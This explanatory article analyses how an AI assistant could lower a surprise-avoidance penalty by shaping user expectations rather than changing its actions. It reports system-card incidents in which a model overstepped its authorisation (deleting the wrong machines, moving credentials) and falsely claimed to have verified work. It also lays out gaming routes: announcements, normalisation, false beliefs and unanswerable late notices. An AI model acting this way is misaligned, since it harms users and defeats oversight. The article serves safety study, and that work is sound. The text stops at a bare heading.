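# Gaming a surprise-avoidance criterion by shaping what the user expects

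## What does it mean for an AI assistant to avoid surprising its user?

An AI assistant that can run commands, send messages or spend money on a person's behalf can usually carry out a task in several ways, and the person will have thought of only some of them. A surprise-avoidance criterion penalises or forbids the ways the user would not have expected. An assistant can satisfy this criterion by choosing an action the user already expects, or by changing what the user expects, for instance by announcing a drastic step and then taking it as it would have anyway. The second method is called expectation-shaping, and it lowers surprise without changing the action.

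An incident from 2026 helps show what the rule is for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its GPT-5.6 models, describes a user inside OpenAI who authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, could not find those names in one namespace (a part of the system's directory). Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed active processes and force-removed worktrees (working copies of a code project). Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected. The card uses the phrase "destructive cleanup" and does not state outright that Sol deleted the machines themselves.

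The user had agreed to the deletion of machines, so a check on the type of action alone would have allowed this. But the user had no reason to expect Sol to touch those particular machines. In another incident from the same card, a remote job could not read its cloud files. Sol searched hidden credential caches on the local computer, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote host, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the pipeline running but had not authorised it to find credentials and move them between machines. According to the card, Sol also edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew that it had not. This incident fits the pattern less well, since a false report is wrong whether or not the reader expected it.

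OpenAI traces such behaviour partly to the model reading instructions too permissively and assuming that it may do anything the user has not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. A surprise-avoidance criterion reverses that default by requiring the assistant, when the user has given no instruction, to estimate whether the user would have expected the action.

### Strategies, credences and the surprise score

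No published text seems to define a surprise-avoidance criterion in terms of a user's credences. The closest research is on explicable planning, in which a machine looks for plans that a human observer would expect. The definitions below therefore combine standard parts for this purpose.

A *strategy* is a course of action by which the assistant could carry out the task, at a stated level of detail. The user's *credence* in a strategy is the probability that the user gives to the assistant's using it. Hardly anyone carries such numbers around, so it is best to think of a credence as a summary of how the person would bet if someone asked. The assistant cannot read credences directly either. It works from an *expectation model*, which is the system's estimate of the user's credences over the available strategies. If p(s) is the probability that the expectation model gives to strategy s, then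 the *surprise score* of s, in bits, is

surprise(s) = −log₂ p(s)

A strategy scores 0 bits if the model assigns it a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability is one half, and one more bit for each further halving. Information theory calls this quantity surprisal.

Invented numbers for the virtual machines show how the score behaves. Suppose the expectation model contains four strategies for the moment when the three names do not turn up:

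| Strategy | p(s) | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|
| Report that the names are missing and ask | 0.60 | 0.7 bits |
| Look for the same names in other namespaces and delete those machines | 0.30 | 1.7 bits |
| Stop and do nothing | 0.099 | 3.3 bits |
| Clean up three other machines | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

The criterion has little content unless it specifies how much detail to use when describing a strategy. If the last strategy is described as "delete three virtual machines", it is indistinguishable from what the user requested and scores near zero. With too much detail, everything becomes surprising. If the assistant could word its question to the user in a thousand equally likely ways, each exact wording would have a probability of 0.0006 and a score of 10.7 bits, which is more than the score for wrecking the wrong machines. A sensible description keeps the differences the user would care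 about (which machines, whose credentials, how much money) and ignores the rest. Choosing that level of detail takes some knowledge of what the user cares about, so the criterion is not free of value judgements.

A system can use the score in two ways. Under a penalty, the assistant picks the strategy with the highest value of

value(s) − λ × surprise(s)

where value(s) measures how well the strategy does the task and λ sets the price of a bit. Under a hard limit, it picks the most valuable strategy among those whose surprise score does not exceed some threshold τ, whatever the others have to offer.

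The difference shows up when the assistant has a lot to gain. In the table, cleaning up the other machines scores about 9.2 bits more than asking. With λ at one point per bit, the assistant will go ahead if it values finishing the clean-up at more than 9.2 points above stopping to ask. A fixed penalty therefore won't deter an assistant that values finishing highly enough. This is relevant to the GPT-5.6 incidents because persistence acts much like a high value on finishing, though OpenAI does not describe it this way. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the rise in such behaviour, and it saw stronger effects when the system prompt emphasised persistence.

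A hard limit can't be outweighed, but it has other faults. It treats everything below the threshold as equally acceptable, so under a limit of 7 bits, a harmful strategy at 6.9 bits passes without penalty. It may also leave the assistant with no useful action it is allowed to take. It can usually still ask the user, since few people find a question astonishing, but questions take time. The GPT-5.6 card has a separate test for agents that ask for confirmation when the task is already clear enough to carry out, and it classes this as a way of avoiding the task. A designer could combine the two forms, with a penalty for mild surprises and a limit for extreme ones.

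### Why a rough model of the user might be enough

The criterion is attractive because it requires relatively little knowledge. An assistant that avoided all harmful strategies by weighing them against the user's values would first need an account of those values, and nobody has a complete account of their own values or anyone else's. Guessing what the user expects is much easier. We can tell that the owner of machine 6 does not expect a colleague's clean-up job to wipe their work without knowing what they want from life.

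Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in essays of the mid-2010s about what he called act-based agents. An act-based agent has no long-run goal of its own and, at each step, takes the action that its user would want or approve of in the short term. Christiano used the term for several designs, including systems that imitate the user's choices and systems that take whichever action the user would rate highest. He argued roughly that a system pursuing a person's long-term values needs to get those values right, and that a mistake in them may stay hidden until the system has done damage. People's short-term preferences include some simple ones, such as wanting the system not to deceive them, to keep them informed, and to let them correct it or switch it off. In his view, a system can learn these preferences without a theory of the good life, and if it respects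 them, the user can still notice and correct its other mistakes.

A surprise-avoidance criterion simplifies the problem in the same way as this argument, but goes a step further than Christiano did. He wrote about preferences and approval, which are judgements of an action, while the criterion uses the user's credence, which is only a forecast of it. Forecasts are easier to model, and for drastic strategies they will often agree with preferences, because people tend to give tasks to assistants they trust not to do dreadful things. The case for the criterion depends entirely on that correlation, which the definition of the score does not guarantee.

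The model's estimates of the user's credences can be rough because the score depends on their logarithms. If the model misjudges a credence by a factor of k, the score moves by log₂ k bits, so a fourfold error shifts it by only two bits. Suppose the invented table has a hard limit of 7 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.8 per cent. The model would have to overrate the user's credence in the substitution almost eightfold before the limit allowed it, and underrate the credence in a simple question by a factor of about 77 before the limit ruled out asking. With gaps this wide, a crude estimate sorts the strategies correctly. Crude estimates are much less reliable for strategies that lie close together, such as searching one more namespace or searching five, and the criterion does little to separate these.

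The calculation also assumes that the errors are accidental, so it gives no assurance about a system that looks for strategies whose scores happen to be too low, or that lowers the scores itself.

### Expectations in OpenAI's own standards

OpenAI's rules for its models already refer to what users expect. The main document is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added one principle on controlling and communicating side effects and another on keeping to an agreed scope of autonomy, as its models moved beyond chat into work as agents.

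In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to tailor its actions narrowly to the objective and to minimise the chance of "bad surprises", defined as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" from actions that the user might not have meant to allow. The outcome must therefore be bad and lasting as well as unexpected. In one example from the same edition, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and to delete promotional emails from the past six months. The approved response is to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, because a mistake would be hard to undo. Deletion would have had a very low surprise score because the user had explicitly asked for it, so avoiding surprise alone would not have given the assistant a reason to archive the emails instead.

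OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026, and the newest edition may word the rule differently. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports from the changelog that the control and communication of side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. A user can set aside a user-level principle by saying so, whereas in the 2025 edition this was a root-level principle, which no developer or user could override. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, was sorry to see the demotion, but passed on the view of Opus, an AI model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. The change does make it more important to know what the assistant told the user before the user set the principle aside.

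An example from the new edition comes close to making the case for surprise avoidance. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the assistant to get a $150 change fee on an air ticket waived "by any means". The airline's customer service says that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The assistant has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay, and may not invent a death in the family. OpenAI can justify this result by honesty alone, but a surprise criterion would probably lead to it too. Few people who write "by any means" expect the assistant to fake a bereavement, and nobody would have to list the forbidden tricks in advance.

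The same edition also contains a good reason not to make surprise the only test. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI argues that a model which follows instructions only literally fails where its abilities are most needed, in cases that its users did not fully anticipate. A strict limit on surprise would restrict the model in those same cases, because a user who wants a better solution than they can think of is asking for something to which they give a low credence.

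The GPT-5.6 card instead uses expectations as part of a measurement. To forecast how Sol would behave as an internal coding agent, OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue the openings of internal sessions in a simulated environment. A monitor then graded the severity of the final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". The card's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking for approval and disabling monitoring systems. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor has assigned it only in synthetic tests.

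Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use, although it describes the absolute rates as low. The simulation was fairly realistic but imperfect. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart. OpenAI cautions that internal use differs from public use.

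Level 3 combines two conditions, a failure to anticipate and a strong objection, and either can occur without the other. A user may be delighted by something they did not anticipate, as when an agent asked to fix one bug also reports the cause of three others. Someone who has twice watched an agent search for stored credentials will half expect a third search, but has not agreed to it and may still object. Scoring surprise alone would wrongly penalize the bug report and permit the third search.

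Requiring an objection fixes only the bug report case. Level 3 requires both surprise and an objection, so, read literally, it excludes an unwelcome action that the user has come to expect. OpenAI's wording offers some protection against this because it refers to a reasonable user rather than the particular user. How much protection depends on whether this reasonable user has read the agent's messages beforehand, which the definition doesn't specify.

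### Goodhart's law

The card describes severity level 3 as a means of counting and comparing. A measure faces a different problem when a system chooses its actions to score well on it. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law now refers more generally to the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it.

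In a surprise-avoidance criterion, the user's low credence that the assistant will use a strategy stands in for something like "the user would not want this". This works as long as the user's expectations form independently of the assistant's wish to carry out that strategy. But an assistant spends much of its time shaping those expectations through plans, progress reports, warnings, and explanations of why a step is routine. It can lower the surprise score, −log₂ p(s), either by choosing a more ordinary strategy or by making the same strategy sound ordinary, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

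## How can an agent lower measured surprise without changing what it does?

An assistant that can talk to its user has to choose both what to tell the user and what to do. Let m stand for the message, which may be silence, and s for the strategy. Under the penalty form of the criterion, the assistant picks the pair with the highest value of

V(s) + k × log₂ p(s | m)

This is the earlier penalty with a message m added and k in place of λ. The term p(s | m) is the expectation model's estimate of the user's credence in s after the message. The score now depends on both m and s, and the assistant controls both.

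No published paper seems to state this objective, though its parts are familiar. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a human's beliefs as a function that maps each observation to a probability distribution over the courses of action the AI may have followed. If the observations are messages, p(s | m) is the same kind of function, except that the user reads the message before the assistant acts.

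### A worked example: freeing disk space

Suppose a user asks the assistant to free some disk space. The assistant could archive old logs, clear caches, or wipe the staging server, where developers test changes on a copy of the live system. The numbers below are invented, with k = 1.

| Strategy | V(s) | Credence under silence | Net score | Credence after the message | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
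| Archive old logs | 5 | 0.90 | 4.85 | 0.451 | 3.85 |
| Clear caches | 6 | 0.098 | 2.65 | 0.049 | 1.65 |
| Wipe the staging server | 10 | 0.002 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 9.00 |

If the assistant stays silent, it archives the logs. Wiping them would be twice as valuable, but it would also cause about 9 bits of surprise, which cancels the advantage.

Now suppose the assistant writes that it is going to wipe the staging server to make room. The user isn't sure whether it means this, so their credence in the wipe rises to one half and the other two credences shrink in proportion. The wipe now nets 9 and archiving about 3.85, so the assistant wipes the server. The wipe destroys the same files it would have destroyed without the message, and the user hasn't agreed to it and may not even have replied.

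The user does not have to find the announcement very believable. If q is the new credence in the wipe, the wipe overtakes archiving when

10 + log₂ q > 5 + log₂ (0.90 × (1 − q) / 0.998)

which simplifies to q / (1 − q) > 0.0282, or q above about 2.7 per cent. The wipe's 5 extra points of value pay for 5 bits of surprise, so it wins as soon as the user considers archiving less than 32 times as likely as wiping. Under silence the ratio is 450. A remark that wiping the staging server would also free some space might be enough to close that gap.

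This calculation compares the two strategies after the same message. The assistant could also say nothing and archive for 4.85. To beat that option, the wipe needs a credence of about 2.8 per cent.

A designer might respond by increasing k, the penalty on surprise. Announcing the wipe and carrying it out beats archiving in silence when q exceeds 0.90 × 2^(−5/k). The required credence is about 16 per cent at k = 2 and 64 per cent at k = 10, but it never exceeds 90 per cent for any k. A larger penalty therefore only requires a more convincing message. An assistant that has always done what it announced can more easily send one, because its user has learned to believe it. If the assistant can bring the user's credence in any strategy close to 1 by announcing it, the surprise term is close to zero and the assistant chooses almost entirely by V(s).

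A hard limit does no better, because it does not compare the wipe with archiving. Under the 7-bit limit used earlier, the wipe needs a credence of only 0.8 per cent to pass. Another formula for surprise may not help either. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a paper on modelling how people infer what others are thinking, describes negative log-probability as arguably the simplest measure of surprise, but notes that it penalises an action with equally likely alternatives, even if the action is among the best available. The paper therefore also considers a measure that compares the action's probability with that of the most likely action. After the announcement, the wipe is the most likely action, so its surprise under this measure would be zero.

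### The causal path

The assistant lowers the surprise score by sending a message that changes what the user expects. Its strategy also affects the score, but it changes what happens to the disk as well, while the message affects only what the user thinks.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to check whether such a path can matter to an agent. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the agent's decision, the utility it tries to maximise and the other variables in its environment. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the effect of its decision on that variable changes how much utility it gets. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The theorem covers a single decision, so the choice of message and strategy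 has to be treated as one decision. The path through the user's expectation then meets the condition.

The theorem shows only that the incentive is possible for some set of numbers, but it does arise in the disk-space example. If we keep the wipe but restore the expectation the user would have had if the assistant had stayed silent, the total drops from 9 to 1.03. The difference of about 8 points comes entirely from the assistant's effect on the user's expectation.

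Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may earn more by changing those opinions, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions and make the user's clicks easier to predict. They remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. Surprise can be measured the same way, against a model of the user's expectations that is fixed in advance.

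### Why no intent to deceive is needed

Suppose that during training the assistant sometimes happens to mention a drastic step before taking it and sometimes doesn't. The runs in which it gives notice score higher, so training reinforces both the habit of giving notice and the drastic steps that are now rewarded. This can happen without the assistant ever representing the user as someone to outwit, and a person reading the transcripts might think it was just being polite.

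*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same ambiguity in recommender systems. If designers judge a system by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict, even though the designers wanted only the first.

In one test, Krueger and colleagues used a learner that consists of just two adjustable values, too simple to have intentions. It has to guess two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to predict. Under ordinary training, the learner passed the test by guessing zero for both. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of training that repeatedly replaced the worst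 learners with copies of the best, and this could produce high rates of failure. The learners that failed guessed badly on one number, which made the other predictable.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner engages in it. The disk-space example shows only that the incentive is present. An assistant might never find the right message, or its training might not connect the message with the later score.

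In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) also separate incentive from intent. They attribute intent to a system only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Some capable assistants may meet that standard, and an assistant that worked out the 2.7 per cent threshold before writing to its user would. But a designer who looks only for such planning will miss systems that learned to shape the user's expectations through training.

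### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four categories, all of which can affect a surprise score:

- **Regressional:** choosing the best score also selects for errors in the measurement. An assistant that looks for low surprise will tend to find strategies that the expectation model wrongly considers ordinary.
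- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the system into unusual conditions, where the measure and the goal no longer go together. A user who has come to expect the worst from every tool may find a harmful action quite unsurprising.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes on the measure, or on something that affects it, and the intervention breaks its connection with the goal.
- **Adversarial:** an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure causes the breakdown.

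Expectation-shaping is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect, a subtype of the adversarial category. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras to kill. In a normal cobra effect, a regulator uses an incentive to tie an agent's goal to a metric. The agent then changes another cause of the metric, one that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant.

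In their simple model of this effect, the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The surprise-avoidance formula has the same form, with V(s) as the old goal and k × log₂ p(s | m) as the metric. The overlooked cause is the assistant's own message, which a designer would have left out if they assumed the user's expectations were fixed.

The normal cobra effect is adversarial because of who causes it, but it works through a causal mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Because the mechanism is causal, forcing the assistant to stay silent stops the failure in the disk-space example, and the assistant goes back to archiving logs. Silence would not fix an expectation model that misjudges the user, and it would not help if the user already expects the worst.

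Other authors use the labels differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves "adversarial Goodhart" for a model that actively manipulates the proxy used to score it, and considers the models in its own experiments too weak to do so. Elaborate manipulation may require a powerful system, as that usage suggests, but an assistant needs very little power to mention a plan before carrying it out. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and the narrower term "cobra effect" does describe this problem more precisely.

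A related term is feedback tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses for an agent that influences how people train or update its reward function. The assistant's messages do update part of its reward, the expectation model, but they need not corrupt it. The model may follow the user's changing expectations perfectly, as the designer intended, so a better expectation model would not solve the problem. The broadest term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

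### Three routes to a lower score

An assistant can raise the user's credence that it will use a strategy by truthfully announcing the strategy, normalising it or instilling a false belief. These methods leave the user with different beliefs, so different safeguards might catch them.

In a *true announcement*, the assistant says what it is going to do and then does it. The user's new expectation is accurate, so a check on honesty finds nothing wrong. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, the assistant can make its own forecast come true. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), which applies active inference, a theory of the brain, to working with robots, notes that an agent can avoid surprise by changing either its beliefs or the world. When the surprise is the agent's own, changing its beliefs means learning, and the world limits what it can sensibly believe. With a true announcement, the assistant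 changes the user's beliefs and then changes the world to match them. Whether the announcement is fair depends on its form, including how much time it leaves the user to reply.

With *normalisation*, the assistant makes the wipe seem ordinary. It might delete a scratch folder this week and a test database the next, or describe wiping servers as routine housekeeping. The user forecasts from what they have seen and been told, so the forecast may again be accurate. Normalisation is harder to notice than an announcement because no single step has to look alarming.

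With a *false belief*, the assistant raises the credence by misleading the user. It might claim that company policy requires a monthly wipe of the staging server, or call the wipe "clearing temporary files", so that the user expects something harmless and the expectation model counts this as expecting the wipe. The assistant can also mislead without lying. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop another person from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Similarly, an assistant could give the user a false picture by mentioning only the occasions on which wiping a staging server did no harm.

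A rule against deception addresses only the last of these routes. It may make the true announcement more effective, since a user who knows that the assistant never lies will believe its announcements more strongly.

### What the assistant needs

All three routes depend on the same conditions, and each can fail if one of them is missing. The assistant needs a channel through which it can affect the user, an expectation model that updates on what passes through the channel, and a reward that depends on the updated model. What each condition involves varies with the route:

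| Route | Channel to the user | Expectation model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True announcement | One message before the action | Updates on stated intentions | Scores the action after the message |
| Normalisation | Repeated actions or descriptions that the user notices | Carries past behaviour forward | Links early steps to later scores |
| False belief | A claim that the user is unlikely to check | Updates on the claim or on its effect | Scores the action before anyone corrects the belief |

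An agent can change what a user expects through a progress log, a file name or a visible habit, as well as through chat. Closing every channel would be a poor remedy, because users need reports and warnings. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that we may want to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences without preventing the changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Affecting what a person sees is not always a fault in an assistant either, since Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes.

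An agent can lower measured surprise by changing the expectation model's estimate, even if the user's expectations stay the same. If the assistant mentions the wipe on the fortieth page of a log, a model built on the assumption that the user reads everything will raise its estimate to 0.5, while the user's actual credence stays at 0.002. This failure is related to expectation-shaping but distinct from it, and a better model would help. If designers record the model before the interaction and never update it, the announced wipe still nets only 1.03, though a fixed model has other problems.

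The reward condition concerns what training or selection responds to. An assistant can keep an up-to-date model of its user so that it can converse well, without anyone scoring it against that model. A company that never trains on surprise scores may still use them to choose between versions of its assistant. It then favours the version whose habits lower the score most, much like the outer loop in the test with two random numbers.

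The training horizon also has to be long enough to include the reward from shaping expectations. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an agent trained over fewer than N steps cannot carry out influence that takes N steps. A short horizon would therefore hinder normalisation, which is rewarded late. It would do less to hinder announcements, since the agent can send the message and perform the wipe in a single step. The same paper shows that some kinds of influence increase reward even for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

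### Is a user who expects the action still wronged?

One might object that the assistant has done nothing wrong, since the criterion exists to protect users from surprises and this user is no longer surprised. A developer who reads that the staging server is about to be deleted can copy her files, warn her colleagues or tell the assistant to stop. The user in the GPT-5.6 incident had no such chance before the assistant acted on the wrong machines.

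This is a good argument for warnings that leave time to act, but the formula doesn't reward the assistant for leaving that time. Suppose the user stops the announced wipe with probability r, and the assistant then archives the logs instead, as the user now fully expects, for a net score of 5. The expected total is 9 − 4r. Even if the user always stops the wipe, the total is 5, compared with 4.85 for archiving in silence, so the assistant always gains by announcing. This is harmless as long as the user can really stop the wipe, but the total is highest when r is zero. Among messages that raise the credence equally, the assistant therefore does best with the one least likely to get an answer, such as a note sent in the middle of the night a minute before the wipe.

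A user who can't stop the wipe loses the same files whether they gave it a probability of 0.002 or 0.5. Expecting an action is also different from accepting it. Carroll and colleagues, discussing manipulation, hold that a person who knows about an attempt to influence them is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they don't. They are writing about influence on people rather than the deletion of files, but the distinction applies here too. If the assistant announces the wipe openly, the user can't object that it was hidden, but can still object that nobody agreed to it.

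The objection is harder to answer if the user comes to approve of the action, not just expect it. In their paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that if only the person's final view counts, the system has "carte blanche" to influence it.

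Scoring surprise after the message creates the same problem and is harder to justify. Alice at least endorses the outcome, whereas the user in the disk-space example only has to think the wipe slightly more likely than before for measured surprise to fall.

The user's original view should not automatically take priority. Carroll and colleagues show that judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lock them into views they might otherwise have outgrown. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. New information can also be a good reason for expectations to change. Suppose the assistant truthfully reports that an intruder has put malware on the staging server and that wiping the server is the usual remedy. The user now thinks a wipe is more likely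 because they have learned something important, and they may well want the assistant to go ahead.

The authors also note that changing the story behind one of their examples, without changing its mathematics, can make the influence look desirable instead of sinister. The surprise formula likewise can't distinguish desirable influence from sinister influence. If the malware report and the bare announcement both raise the credence in the wipe from 0.002 to 0.5, each lowers the surprise score by about 8 bits.

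## What happens when a planner may change either its plan or the human's expectations?

The surprise formula rewards any message that makes the chosen strategy look more likely, whatever the message contains. Researchers in human-aware planning, a branch of AI that studies machines working alongside people, deliberately built planners that can change either their plan or the person's expectations, but they restricted what a planner may tell the person.

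A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, usually at the lowest total cost. Its model specifies the starting state, the goal, and each action's cost, preconditions and effects. A person watching a robot also has a model of it, which may be outdated or wrong, so the robot's lowest-cost plan can look wasteful or dangerous to that person. Much of the research on this mismatch comes from the Yochan Lab at Arizona State University. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book based on the lab's work, describes two responses. The machine can conform to people's expectations or change them by explaining itself.

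### Conforming to what the observer expects

In this literature a plan is *explicable* to the extent that it is close to the plan the observer expects. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, define an explicable plan as one that minimises

cost(plan) + distance(plan, expected plan)

The distance people perceive between the two plans is what matters, but nobody can measure it directly, so Kulkarni and colleagues estimated it from three distances a computer can calculate. These compare the plans' actions, their causal links (where one action produces something the next one needs) and the states the robot passes through.

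Kulkarni and colleagues showed 20 licensed drivers simulations of an autonomous car to connect these distances with human judgement. The drivers labelled each action as explicable or not, and a plan's score was the fraction of its actions labelled explicable. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. The researchers built the observer's model from the majority answers and left out two questions that divided the group. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted a plan's score from its distances to the nearest expected plan. It accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in scores for the car and 75 per cent for a delivery robot, whose observer model came from an expert instead of a survey.

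The planner used these predictions to search for more explicable plans within a cost limit. Ten people then scored the car's plans on 13 test problems. On average, they scored the explicable plan higher than the lowest-cost plan on every problem, and on seven of them the explicable plan also cost more. Sometimes only the order of actions changed, as when the car switched on its indicator before changing lanes instead of afterwards. The delivery robot had to do more work, carrying a drink and an electronic device on separate trips because the drink might spill, although taking both on one tray would have been quicker.

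These studies were small, and the labels may measure more than expectation. Someone who marks "put the cup on top of the laptop" as inexplicable may not have expected it, or may just think it's a bad idea. A score learned from such labels could reflect some of the disapproval that a pure surprise score leaves out.

An explicable planner takes the observer's model as given and adjusts only the plan, so it can't lower the distance by talking. But it isn't always honest. If the observer wrongly believes a corridor is blocked, a robot that avoids the corridor will look sensible and leave the mistake in place. Kulkarni and colleagues mention deception by deliberately conforming to wrong expectations as a topic for future work.

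### Editing the observer's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, keep the plan and change the observer's model instead. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Write the robot's model and the person's model as lists of single facts, such as "moving requires a tucked arm".
2. Find the cheapest plan in the robot's model.
3. Check whether this plan is also the cheapest in the person's model. If it is, the robot has nothing to explain.
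4. If it isn't, change one fact in the person's model to match the robot's and check again. Try single changes first, then pairs, then larger sets, until the plan comes out cheapest.

The explanation is the set of changes that achieves this. In one example, a Fetch robot has to carry a block to another place. The robot can topple if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised, so in its model it must tuck its arm and crouch before moving. A single tuck action does both. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person doesn't know about the requirement and sees the tuck as a wasted step. Once the robot tells them that moving requires a tucked arm, its plan is optimal in their model too.

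This explanation leaves out the torso. If the person later finds out that the robot must also crouch before moving, they will expect a separate crouching action, because they don't know that tucking lowers the torso. The original plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation that still works whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For the Fetch robot, it contains two facts: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

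They tested the method on standard planning problems and created the "human" models by deleting random parts of the robot's model. In four problems about stacking blocks, where the two models differed in ten facts, the shortest explanations contained two or three facts and the durable ones three to five. In one of these problems, finding the shortest explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three facts and almost two hours when they differed in ten. No people took part in these tests. The method assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot and accepts every fact in the explanation.

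Model reconciliation shapes what the person expects, but in the Fetch example this is clearly good. The person was mistaken about something that matters for safety, and the robot might have fallen over if it had done what they expected.

### Putting a price on explanation

Conforming costs the robot extra work, and explaining costs it words. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a planner trade these costs against each other. It chooses a plan π and an explanation E to minimise

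|E| + α × (C(π) − C*)

where |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, C(π) is the cost of the plan in the robot's model, and C* is the cost of the robot's cheapest plan. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the cheapest one in the person's model after the explanation.

The parameter α sets how many explained facts one unit of extra cost is worth. If α is zero, the planner ignores cost and picks the plan that needs the least explaining. If α is large enough, it picks its lowest-cost plan and explains whatever that plan requires. In a demonstration, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside, who has only the old map. With a low α, the robot clears some rubble, takes a route close to the expected one and reports one change to the map. With a higher α, it goes through a passage that the collapse opened and reports three changes.

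Chakraborti and colleagues report typical explanation lengths and plan costs from a user study of this rescue task. The last column below applies their objective to those figures, as though the three plans were options on a single map:

| Plan | Facts explained | Plan cost | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

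With these numbers, the planner chooses the explicable plan when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan from there up to 0.5, and its own optimal plan above 0.5.

In the study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for seeing an explanation. They asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but still did about a third of the time. They asked about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's optimal plans, because both looked suboptimal on the old map. Balancing therefore shortened the explanations but didn't reduce how often people asked for them. The reported counts should be treated with some caution, because the paper lists 382 plans that required explanations, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324 plans.

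The planner chooses a message and a course of action together, as in the two-input formula from the disk-space example. Here each fact in the message adds to a penalty, but the penalty depends on the message's length, not on how much the message changes. Reporting a clear corridor adds one unit, and so would any other single fact, however drastic the plan it makes acceptable. Chakraborti and colleagues were thinking of robots with poor radio links, for which penalizing length is reasonable. But the penalty would do very little to discourage expectation-shaping, since announcing the wipe of a staging server takes one short sentence.

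### Explanations as steps in the plan

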